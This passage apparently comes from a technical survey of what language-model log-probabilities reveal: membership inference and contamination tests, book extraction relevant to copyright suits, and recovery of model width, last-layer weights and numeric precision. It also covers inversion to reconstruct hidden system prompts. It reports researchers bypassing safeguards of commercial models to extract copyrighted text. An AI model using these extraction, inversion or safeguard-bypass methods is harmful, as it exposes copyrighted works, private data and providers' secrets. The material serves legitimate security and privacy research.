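Log-probabilities are still useful for measuring the result in this work. A researcher who patches one layer can see how much the probability of the correct address falls, even if the agent's text stays the same. But an interface that returns only log-probabilities doesn't let the researcher patch the layer. For this reason, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists log-probabilities separately from activations and gradients in its scheme of evaluator access.

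## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, so an unusually high log-probability can be a sign that the model was trained on a text. Membership inference uses this sign to test whether a given text was in the training data. Contamination tests check whether the data included benchmark questions, because training on them may raise a model's score above its real ability. Memorisation studies measure whether a model has stored a text closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers call recovering such text "extraction", a term they also use for copying the model itself. A memorised text must have been in the training data in some form, but models memorise only a small part of what they train on.

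Evidence of membership, memorisation and contamination would support different claims in a copyright dispute. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) identifies three issues in US lawsuits: whether training on a work is fair use (which needs no permission from the owner), whether the model is a copy of the work, and whether its outputs are copies. Evidence of membership would show that the developer trained on the work, which developers often don't disclose. Evidence of memorisation bears on whether the model or its outputs are copies. Evidence of contamination would mainly help a plaintiff who owned the benchmark.

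*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by January 2026, two US courts had held that training can be fair use, within limits. Both courts noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of the models reproducing their works. A German court had ruled that memorised text can infringe copyright both in the outputs and inside the model, but the case was under appeal. Proving that a text was in the training data may therefore not be enough to win a case, and proving that the model memorised it could matter more.

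### Likelihood scores

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on a text x of N tokens, which is the average negative log-probability per token:

L(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The tester classifies a text as part of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this produces many false positives because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A standard licence notice might have a loss of 1.0 even if the model never trained on that copy, while a poem from the training data might have a loss of 2.5.

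Comparison with a reference model corrects for difficulty. The tester scores the text with a second model that has not trained on it, and subtracts:

score = L(x; tested model) − L(x; reference model)

If the reference model's losses are 1.0 for the notice and 3.5 for the poem, the scores are 0 and −1.0, so the poem now looks more like training data. A suitable reference model is hard to find because it should have trained on similar text that doesn't overlap with the tested model's data, and most developers collect their data from the same web. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes two corrections that don't need a reference model. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression, and the other subtracts the average loss of slightly altered copies of the text.

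Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looks only at the least likely tokens. An unseen text probably contains a few words that surprise the model, such as an unfamiliar name, while training should have made such words less surprising in a text the model has seen. The score is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest values:

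Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

Suppose two passages have ten tokens each. With k = 20, the score uses the two lowest values.

| | Eight likelier tokens | Two least likely tokens | Average of all ten | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | −0.5 each | −5.0 and −7.0 | −1.6 | −6.0 |
| Passage B | −1.5 each | −1.9 and −2.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

Both passages have a loss of 1.6, so no loss threshold can separate them. With a Min-20% threshold of −4, the tester would classify B as training data and A as unseen.

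Shi and colleagues found that Min-K% worked best with k = 20 and reported an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss. Detection improved with longer texts and larger models. However, an unseen text made up of common words may also have no surprising tokens, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to misclassify such texts as training data. A later version, Min-K%++, normalises each token's log-probability, but it needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position.

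### Why these tests need prompt scoring

All of these scores use the log-probability of every token in the tester's text, so they need prompt scoring. If a novelist submits the first half of a page and the model continues it differently, the returned log-probabilities are for the model's continuation, not the rest of the novelist's page.

The novelist could submit the page one token at a time and look for the real next token in each top-20 list. This takes one call per token and works only if the service lets the model continue raw text, which chat services usually don't. In passage A, Min-K% depends on the two least likely tokens, but their probabilities are about 0.7% and 0.09%, so either could be missing from the list. Shi and colleagues were able to apply their method to a GPT-3 model, but most of this research, like the surprisal studies, relies on open-weight models.

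### Comparing a benchmark's original order with shuffled orders

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for contamination that needs no reference model or threshold. Many benchmarks are lists of questions in arbitrary order. If a model was not trained on the list, it should give the published order no higher a log-probability than a random one. A model that was trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and would then give the published order a higher log-probability. Both orders contain the same questions, so the questions' difficulty, topic and date can't explain the difference.

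The basic test shuffles the list m times and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log-probability than the original) / (1 + m)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions, for example 50 groups of 20, and calculate for each group i

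sᵢ = log p(original order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. It can give very small p-values with only a few dozen shuffles per group.

To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The grouped test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed the three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

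Oren and colleagues tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, for contamination with eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% across about 30 tests requires a threshold of roughly 0.0016 for each, so they treat this result as borderline. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination at p < 0.001 in every model it examined except the base version of Gemma.

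The test's limit on false positives holds only if the benchmark's original order is arbitrary. If a benchmark groups questions about the same paragraph, the original order is easier to predict than a shuffled one, even for a model that has never seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's test files had a meaningful order. They recommend that benchmark authors shuffle their data before publication and say so, which would make the test valid. The test would still miss a model trained on paraphrased questions or on the source material for the original questions.

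### Date and topic differences

Shi and colleagues evaluated Min-K% on WikiMIA, a test set they built from Wikipedia. Its members are articles from before 2017, which were probably in the tested models' training data, and its non-members are articles about events from 2023 onwards, which could not have been. This makes the labels reliable, but it also means that the members are older than the non-members. A model trained only on newspapers up to 2020 would probably also predict the older articles better, because the newspapers would have covered the people and events in them. A method could therefore do well on WikiMIA by detecting whether a text is old.

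Duan and colleagues removed this difference by taking members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same collection, the Pile. They tested Pythia models, whose training data is public. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Score | Wikipedia | GitHub code | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.558 |
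| Compressed size | 0.524 | 0.690 | 0.515 |
| Altered copies | 0.520 | 0.660 | 0.511 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.521 |

Scores were close to chance on everything except code. Duan and colleagues conclude that date differences probably explain the earlier success of these methods. They give two reasons why it is hard to detect whether a text was in the training data. First, developers train on huge collections and usually show the model each text about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. Detection improved steadily as models trained on the same data more times. Second, unseen texts share many phrases with the training data. In the average unseen Wikipedia article, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training set.

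The same objection applies to Shi and colleagues' study of books. They set their threshold for GPT-3 using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, and reached an AUROC of 0.88. With that threshold, they classified more than half of the excerpts as training data in nearly 90 of 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a 2020 collection of pirated books. GPT-3 may well have trained on those books, but a test that only detected pre-2023 prose could have given the same result.

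Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new score on it and on Duan and colleagues' benchmark, which doesn't have the date problem. Recent results for the older scores are modest. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% and Min-K%++ had average AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62 on five open-weight models, and did slightly worse on paraphrased texts.

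### Stronger attacks and false positives

These weak results could mean that the attacks were poor or that the models reveal little about membership. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested these explanations by applying LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, to models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the tested model's score on the text resembles. The attack worked better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly train many copies of a commercial model, so an ordinary plaintiff would have to use a weaker test.

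An AUROC near 0.7 is too low to identify individual texts. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the unseen articles would flag 990 of them, along with about 30 of the 100 articles from the training data. A threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the unseen articles would flag about ten of them and one article from the training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* therefore recommends judging attacks by how many training texts they find at very low false-positive rates.

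Pooling many texts gives a much stronger signal than testing one. Suppose training shifts a document's score by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56 for a single document. If the documents' scores are independent, the average scores of 800 members and 800 comparable non-members would differ by four times the standard error. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models only when testers combine evidence in this way, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar move towards testing whole datasets. But pooling also makes other differences between the groups easier to detect. If the 800 non-members were more recent and scored 0.2 standard deviations lower for that reason alone, the evidence of membership would look just as strong.

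### What would count as proof

A court would need to know how often a test indicates that a developer used a text when it did not. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't establish this rate. Measuring it would require scoring the text with models that were otherwise the same but had not trained on it. Nobody outside the company knows the full training set, and retraining a large model many times is too expensive.

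*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the membership tests it examined often flagged unseen examples that were similar to real training examples. It described how a company accused of using a particular record could exploit this weakness by running the accuser's test on similar records the company had never used, and showing the jury how many the test flagged.

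Zhang and colleagues propose three sounder methods: canaries, watermarks and extraction. A canary is random text that the owner plants in a work before publishing it. Suppose an author creates 1,000 equally plausible random strings, adds one chosen at random to a web page and keeps the other 999 private. If a model never trained on the page, the published string has only a one-in-1,000 chance of having the highest log-probability. The author knows this false-positive rate because the choice was random, just as a benchmark's designer can know it by shuffling the questions. A watermark spreads a secret random pattern across the text instead of adding a separate string. Canaries and watermarks must be added before publication, so they can't help with works already published without them.

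Extraction works for older texts. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. A match on a short or widely quoted passage proves less. It shows that the words were in the training data, but they may have come from a review or a quotation site rather than the book itself.

### Measuring memorisation in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues measured how likely open-weight models were to reproduce passages from books. They took sequences of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as a prompt and added up the log-probabilities of the next 50 to get p, the probability that the model would continue with exactly those tokens. They computed each token's probability after restricting the choice to the 40 most likely tokens, as many programs do when generating text. Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce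 all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average token probability of about 0.87. They repeated the measurement every ten characters through 200 books, for 14 models.

Researchers also scored books that a model could not have memorised, a check for false positives that the early membership studies lacked. In a novel published after Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability of at least one in a quadrillion. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied quotations from the book they tested, such as a passage from the King James Bible.

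Memorisation varied greatly between books. The table shows how much of the first *Harry Potter* novel and of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* consisted of text that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability. Kadrey is one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
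| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so a low figure is no evidence that a book was absent from the training data. Averages are also misleading. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from this model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

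Researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of a whole *Harry Potter* novel from only its first few words. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. Closed services usually don't offer beam search.

Cooper and colleagues think these results help both sides in court. A model that contains most of a novel could count as a derivative work, and a company that publishes the weights may be distributing copies. But the models had memorised little of most of the books, so authors may struggle to sue as a class, since each would need separate evidence for every book and model.

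### Extracting books with text alone

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether outsiders could find similar evidence in commercial models without log-probabilities. In August and September 2025, they gave four models a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

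| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. For most combinations of book and model, the researchers recovered no more than 10% of the book. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening.

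These matches are strong evidence that the text was in the training data, and show directly that a commercial service could output it. But a low figure has several possible explanations. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started again from the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more. They could not determine from the text alone how much the model had memorised but did not output.

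Cooper and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it works even if the model refuses to answer. It can also find passages that a model would reproduce only once in 1,000 attempts, and show where they are in the book. A plaintiff can therefore measure memorisation throughout a work if the model is open-weight, but if it is closed, they can prove only the memorisation that is strong enough to appear in its replies, unless a court orders the company to provide more access.

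### Extraction risk under different interface settings

Membership tests that correct for how hard a text is to predict measure how much training raised the text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is, so a weak membership signal doesn't mean that extraction is hard. A standard form email may be easy for any model to predict, so a model could reproduce it even if the test found no sign that the model had trained on it. Training might make an unusual email a billion times more likely and still leave it too improbable for anyone to extract.

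*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes a direct measure of extraction risk that accounts for the interface. An interface has protection level b if extracting any protected passage of a given length takes at least 2ᵇ attempts on average. The paper assumes an attacker who can adjust the sampling settings perfectly for every token. If the correct token is the model's third choice, this attacker excludes all lower-ranked tokens and makes the remaining three equally likely, so the correct token has probability 1/3. In general, a token ranked r has probability 1/r.

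The calculation uses 1/r for a token of rank r if it is in the top-k list the interface reveals, and the model's ordinary probability if it is not. Suppose the three tokens of a secret have ranks 1, 2 and 4 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. With a top-20 list, the estimated chance of extraction is 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so b is 3. If the interface returns only text, the estimated chance is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.006, which means about 167 attempts and a b of about 7.4.

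This method probably exaggerates the benefit of hiding log-probabilities. The attacker's advantage comes from controlling the sampling settings, and a user who sees only text may still be able to set the temperature to 0. The model would then produce the most likely token every time instead of 60% of the time. The top-20 estimate is also a worst case, because a real attacker wouldn't know the correct token's rank in advance.

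Liu and colleagues simulated these settings on open-weight models and did not test commercial services. In their simulation, such an attacker could extract 20% of book passages from Llama 3.1 8B within 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts. The share was 0.4% for a version with further training, including a stage meant to discourage verbatim copying. Limiting the interface as well reduced it to 0.03%.

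### Private data

The tests that could help a copyright owner can also expose private information. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the basic attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tried it on classifiers trained with hospital discharge records. Membership in such a dataset is itself sensitive because it reveals that a person was a patient. This attack requires a candidate record to test. Extraction can reveal details the attacker didn't have, though it usually needs the beginning of the text as a prompt.

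The risk is probably greatest when a company adapts a model to its own records. Developers often train on a small dataset many times over, and Duan and colleagues found that repetition makes it easier to detect whether a text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, on emails from the energy company Enron. Repetitive messages such as form emails were among the easiest to extract, but so were some highly unusual ones. The researchers therefore warn that removing near-duplicates, a common precaution, could make some of the remaining texts easier to extract.

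Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, reduced extraction in tests. Making the guarantee stricter brought little further improvement, especially for ten-token passages, which are about as long as many private details, such as phone numbers and addresses. Removing prompt scoring would stop an outsider from running the likelihood tests on a suspected record, but it would not protect details the model writes out in its replies.

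## What can be extracted from log-probabilities

Log-probabilities contain information about the model as well as its training data. An outsider may be able to use them to infer the model's size or other facts about its design, recover the weights of its last layer, or reconstruct a prompt that a developer has hidden from users. Distillation, which means training a copy on the model's outputs, is a separate threat because it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

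### Why outputs reveal a model's width

Before each new token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The length of this list, d, is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

z = Wh

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 computes 100,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

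Suppose a model has three tokens, *Canberra*, *Sydney* and *Melbourne*, and a width of 1. Its hidden state is a single number, and W is a column of three weights, here 2, 1 and 0.

| Hidden state | Logits | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | −0.14, −2.14, −4.14 |
| −1 | −2, −1, 0 | −2.41, −1.41, −0.41 |

These logits all lie on one line, although three logits could be any point in three-dimensional space. The log-probabilities show the same pattern in their differences, with the difference between *Canberra* and *Melbourne* always twice that between *Sydney* and *Melbourne*. An outsider who sees a few outputs can tell that they all depend on one number, without seeing h or W.

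In general, the logits lie in a space of at most d dimensions. The outsider collects outputs for many prompts, puts them in the columns of a matrix and computes its rank, which is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. The rank grows with each new output until it reaches d, and then stops. In practice, rounding errors can push the computed rank above d, so researchers compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction, and look for a sudden drop to nearly zero. They need values for only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

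Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models. For five of them, the width they found was within about one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Measurements of OpenAI's models

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned top-5 log-probabilities and accepted logit biases. Together, these two features let users recover values for the full vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured five of its models.

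| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers also extracted the last layers of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total, then deleted the data. Their often-cited estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the instruct version. The chat version would have cost about four times as much.

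Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently and did publish a width for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. But they settled on a width of 4,096, reasoning that widths are usually powers of two and that corrupted outputs would make the model look wider than it is. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because babbage-002's width is not a power of two, and neither are the widths of two LLaMA models, 5,120 and 6,656.

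They also inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many. Its total parameter count could be much larger if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

Both groups found that extraction was much cheaper when the interface offered log-probabilities as well as logit bias. Logit bias alone is enough in principle, because the smallest bias that makes a token the model's top choice equals the difference between its logit and the highest one. Finding that bias takes repeated attempts, whereas one request with top-5 log-probabilities reveals four such differences. Carlini and colleagues' best method took 0.25 requests per logit with log-probabilities and 3.7 without. They estimated that log-probabilities reduced the overall cost by about a factor of ten.

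The low-rank structure also reduces the number of calls needed for later measurements. In the three-token example, once an outsider knows the 2-to-1 pattern, a difference of 3 between *Sydney* and *Melbourne* implies a difference of 6 between *Canberra* and *Melbourne*. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would reduce the calls needed for a full set of log-probabilities from 25,000 to about 800. The outsider must first map the output space. They estimated that this would cost about $500 if the service always returned the same values and about $2,700 if the values varied as OpenAI's did.

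### What remains unknown about the last layer

The extracted matrix is not W itself. In the three-token example, weights of 2, 1 and 0 with a hidden state of 1 give the same logits as weights of 4, 2 and 0 with a hidden state of 0.5. For any invertible matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

so the outputs cannot distinguish W from WG. For babbage, with a width of 2,048, G contains about 4.2 million unknown numbers. Carlini and colleagues checked their result by finding the G that best matched the extracted layer to the real one. After this adjustment, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007.

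They also proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the outputs of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. An attacker could in theory narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which would remove about half of its unknown numbers.

Just before the last layer, most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape helps narrow down W. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. They also estimated the cost of doing this for larger models at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

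| Model | Outputs needed | Cost of collecting them |
|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1.2 million | about $1,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a width of 4,650 | 10.8 million | about $150,000 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 33.6 million | about $16 million |

The number of outputs needed to fit the ellipsoid grows with the square of the model's width, and the time needed grows with its sixth power, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. By their rough extrapolation, fitting a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. A faster algorithm might exist, but they know of none.

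Log-probabilities also omit the constant that all the logits share. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal this constant. Computers round large numbers more coarsely because, in the common 32-bit format, the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. A tiny bias can therefore change a biased score just below 32 but disappear in rounding just above it. As a result, which token is chosen under different biases depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them.

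Chen and Gong recovered the original logits for all 128 test prompts with each of three popular serving programs, on servers they ran themselves. They saw only which token the model chose, and used an average of about 118 calls per prompt. They also extracted the last layer of TinyStories-260K, a tiny model, including the part that log-probabilities hide, though G remained unknown. The method requires a prompt's logits to stay exactly the same across repeated calls, a condition commercial services often don't meet.

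An attacker who obtains the last layer still lacks the rest of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, which are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, though they thought it might make other attacks easier, which they didn't test. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the model's width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. The experiments show that log-probabilities can expose trade secrets about a model's design, but they don't show that anyone can use these attacks to steal a working model.

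### Estimating size with less access

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a much more limited interface, which returned only the log-probability of each sampled token and accepted no logit bias. Their program, NightVision, samples many times from each of its prompts, which are strange enough that a model might produce almost any token next. Eventually many of the same tokens turn up after thousands of different prompts. The log-probabilities of these shared tokens form a matrix, and the program estimates the model's width from the matrix's rank.

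NightVision estimates depth, the number of layers, from how long the model takes to produce its first token. For long prompts, this time follows roughly

T ≈ α + β · L · ℓ² · d

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt and d is the width. Ellis and colleagues fitted α and β to models with known designs. Because the formula uses the estimated width, an estimate that is 20% too low makes the depth 25% too high. The program then calculates the parameter count by assuming that the model has the same general layout as Meta's Llama models.

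Ellis and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. The width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for 12, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%. The average error for mixture-of-experts models was lower, at 9%. Even with an accurate width, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. When the program used its own width estimates, the average error in the parameter count was about 65% for larger models. With an error of that size, the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model could be 3 billion or 13 billion.

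The attack is also expensive. To estimate a model's width to within 30%, it needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method would have needed. The median was about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues tested it only on models they ran themselves, and they acknowledge that the timing method is untested in varied serving environments. NightVision shows that returning a single log-probability per token doesn't completely hide a model's width, but in its current form it gives only a rough estimate.

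Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from its text output alone. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions about obscure facts that a model can answer only if it has stored the facts. For example, storing a founding year that could plausibly fall anywhere in a range of about 500 years takes about 9 bits. Models with more parameters can store more such facts, so Li uses open-weight models of known size to convert a closed model's score into a parameter count. The estimate could be wrong if the closed model's training data covered these facts unusually well or poorly. Still, a provider can't rely on hiding log-probabilities to keep a model's approximate size secret.

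### Numerical precision

Log-probabilities can also reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. Many models save time and memory by computing in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits, instead of FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. An interface usually returns log-probabilities as 32-bit numbers either way, which hides the difference. But each log-probability at a given position is a logit minus the same constant, w. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, searches for a value of w that, when added to every log-probability, gives only numbers that a given format can represent.

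In one example, the first three log-probabilities are −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308593, which are 17/8, 49/64 and 79/256 within rounding error. BF16 can represent all three fractions exactly. If adding the same constant to 20 log-probabilities gives values that a number format can all represent, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The chance that 20 BF16 values would all fit a coarser 8-bit format is about one in 10³⁰.

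Researchers tested ten commercial models, with 100 short prompts each, using a program that infers the number format of a model's logits from its log-probabilities. The results indicated FP32 logits for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and BF16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts gave the same format, but the researchers could not confirm the results with the companies. The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones because the program outputs FP32 whenever no coarser format fits, which could also happen if the server rescaled BF16 logits in 32-bit arithmetic before computing the probabilities.

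The method requires several log-probabilities from the same position, so it doesn't work on an interface that returns only the sampled token's value. It also doesn't reveal the precision of the model's other layers. The researchers' online write-up, *precision extraction*, describes the leak as relatively minor and points out that customers could use it to notice if a provider switched to a cheaper, less precise setup.

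### Hidden prompts

Developers often put instructions, called a system message, before the user's text, and may want to keep them secret. Morris, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) that a next-token distribution contains a surprising amount of information about the text before it. When they replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, the distribution still differed slightly many tokens later. Most of the remaining difference was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

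Researchers trained a model, called an inverter, on about two million prompts, each paired with the next-token probability distribution that followed it. Given new distributions from Llama 2 7B, the inverter reconstructed 27% of the prompts exactly. Many of its other reconstructions were close to the original in topic and structure but had the wrong names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as one about *The Catcher in the Rye*. The inverter worked poorly unless it received nearly the whole distribution, so this method would recover little from a list of the 20 most likely tokens.

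*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the low-rank argument to reduce the data required for inversion. Because the logits depend on only d numbers, the log-probabilities of slightly more than d tokens contain as much information as those of the full vocabulary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would mean about 4,600 values per position instead of about 100,000. This reduction made it practical to use many positions in the reply instead of only the first. Later positions helped because models often repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt as they answer.

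The table shows how many prompts to Llama 2 Chat each method recovered exactly. The text-only method is an earlier inverter that reads the model's replies.

| Type of prompt | Text only | Log-probabilities at one position | Log-probabilities at 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the inverter's training prompts | 21.1% | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Programming requests | 16.9% | 8.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 1.2% | 6.6% | 13.0% |

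Log-probabilities from many positions clearly helped recover prompts, but hiding them wouldn't fully protect a prompt. On programming requests, the text-only method did better than the one that used log-probabilities at a single position. An attacker can also sometimes get the prompt by asking for it. The best of 20 handwritten requests recovered 61.5% of programming prompts from the base version of Llama 2, though none exactly from the chat version.

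System messages, the most likely target, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues' inverter scored 34 and 38 on two collections of system messages, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts, on a 0-to-100 scale of token overlap between the reconstruction and the original. Training it further on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 44 and 51. Newer models may also be harder to invert. A similar inverter for Llama 3 Instruct recovered 33% of ordinary prompts exactly and 22% of programming requests.

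Inverters also transferred poorly between models. One trained on Llama 2 7B Chat scored 38 on Mistral 7B, while the text-only method scored 61. An attacker would therefore probably have to train a new inverter on the target model's outputs. Repeating Nazir and colleagues' training with 16 positions per prompt on a closed model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 150 billion log-probabilities. The attacker would also need log-probabilities for the same few thousand tokens at every position, which a top-20 list doesn't provide without logit bias.

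## Checking which model an API is serving

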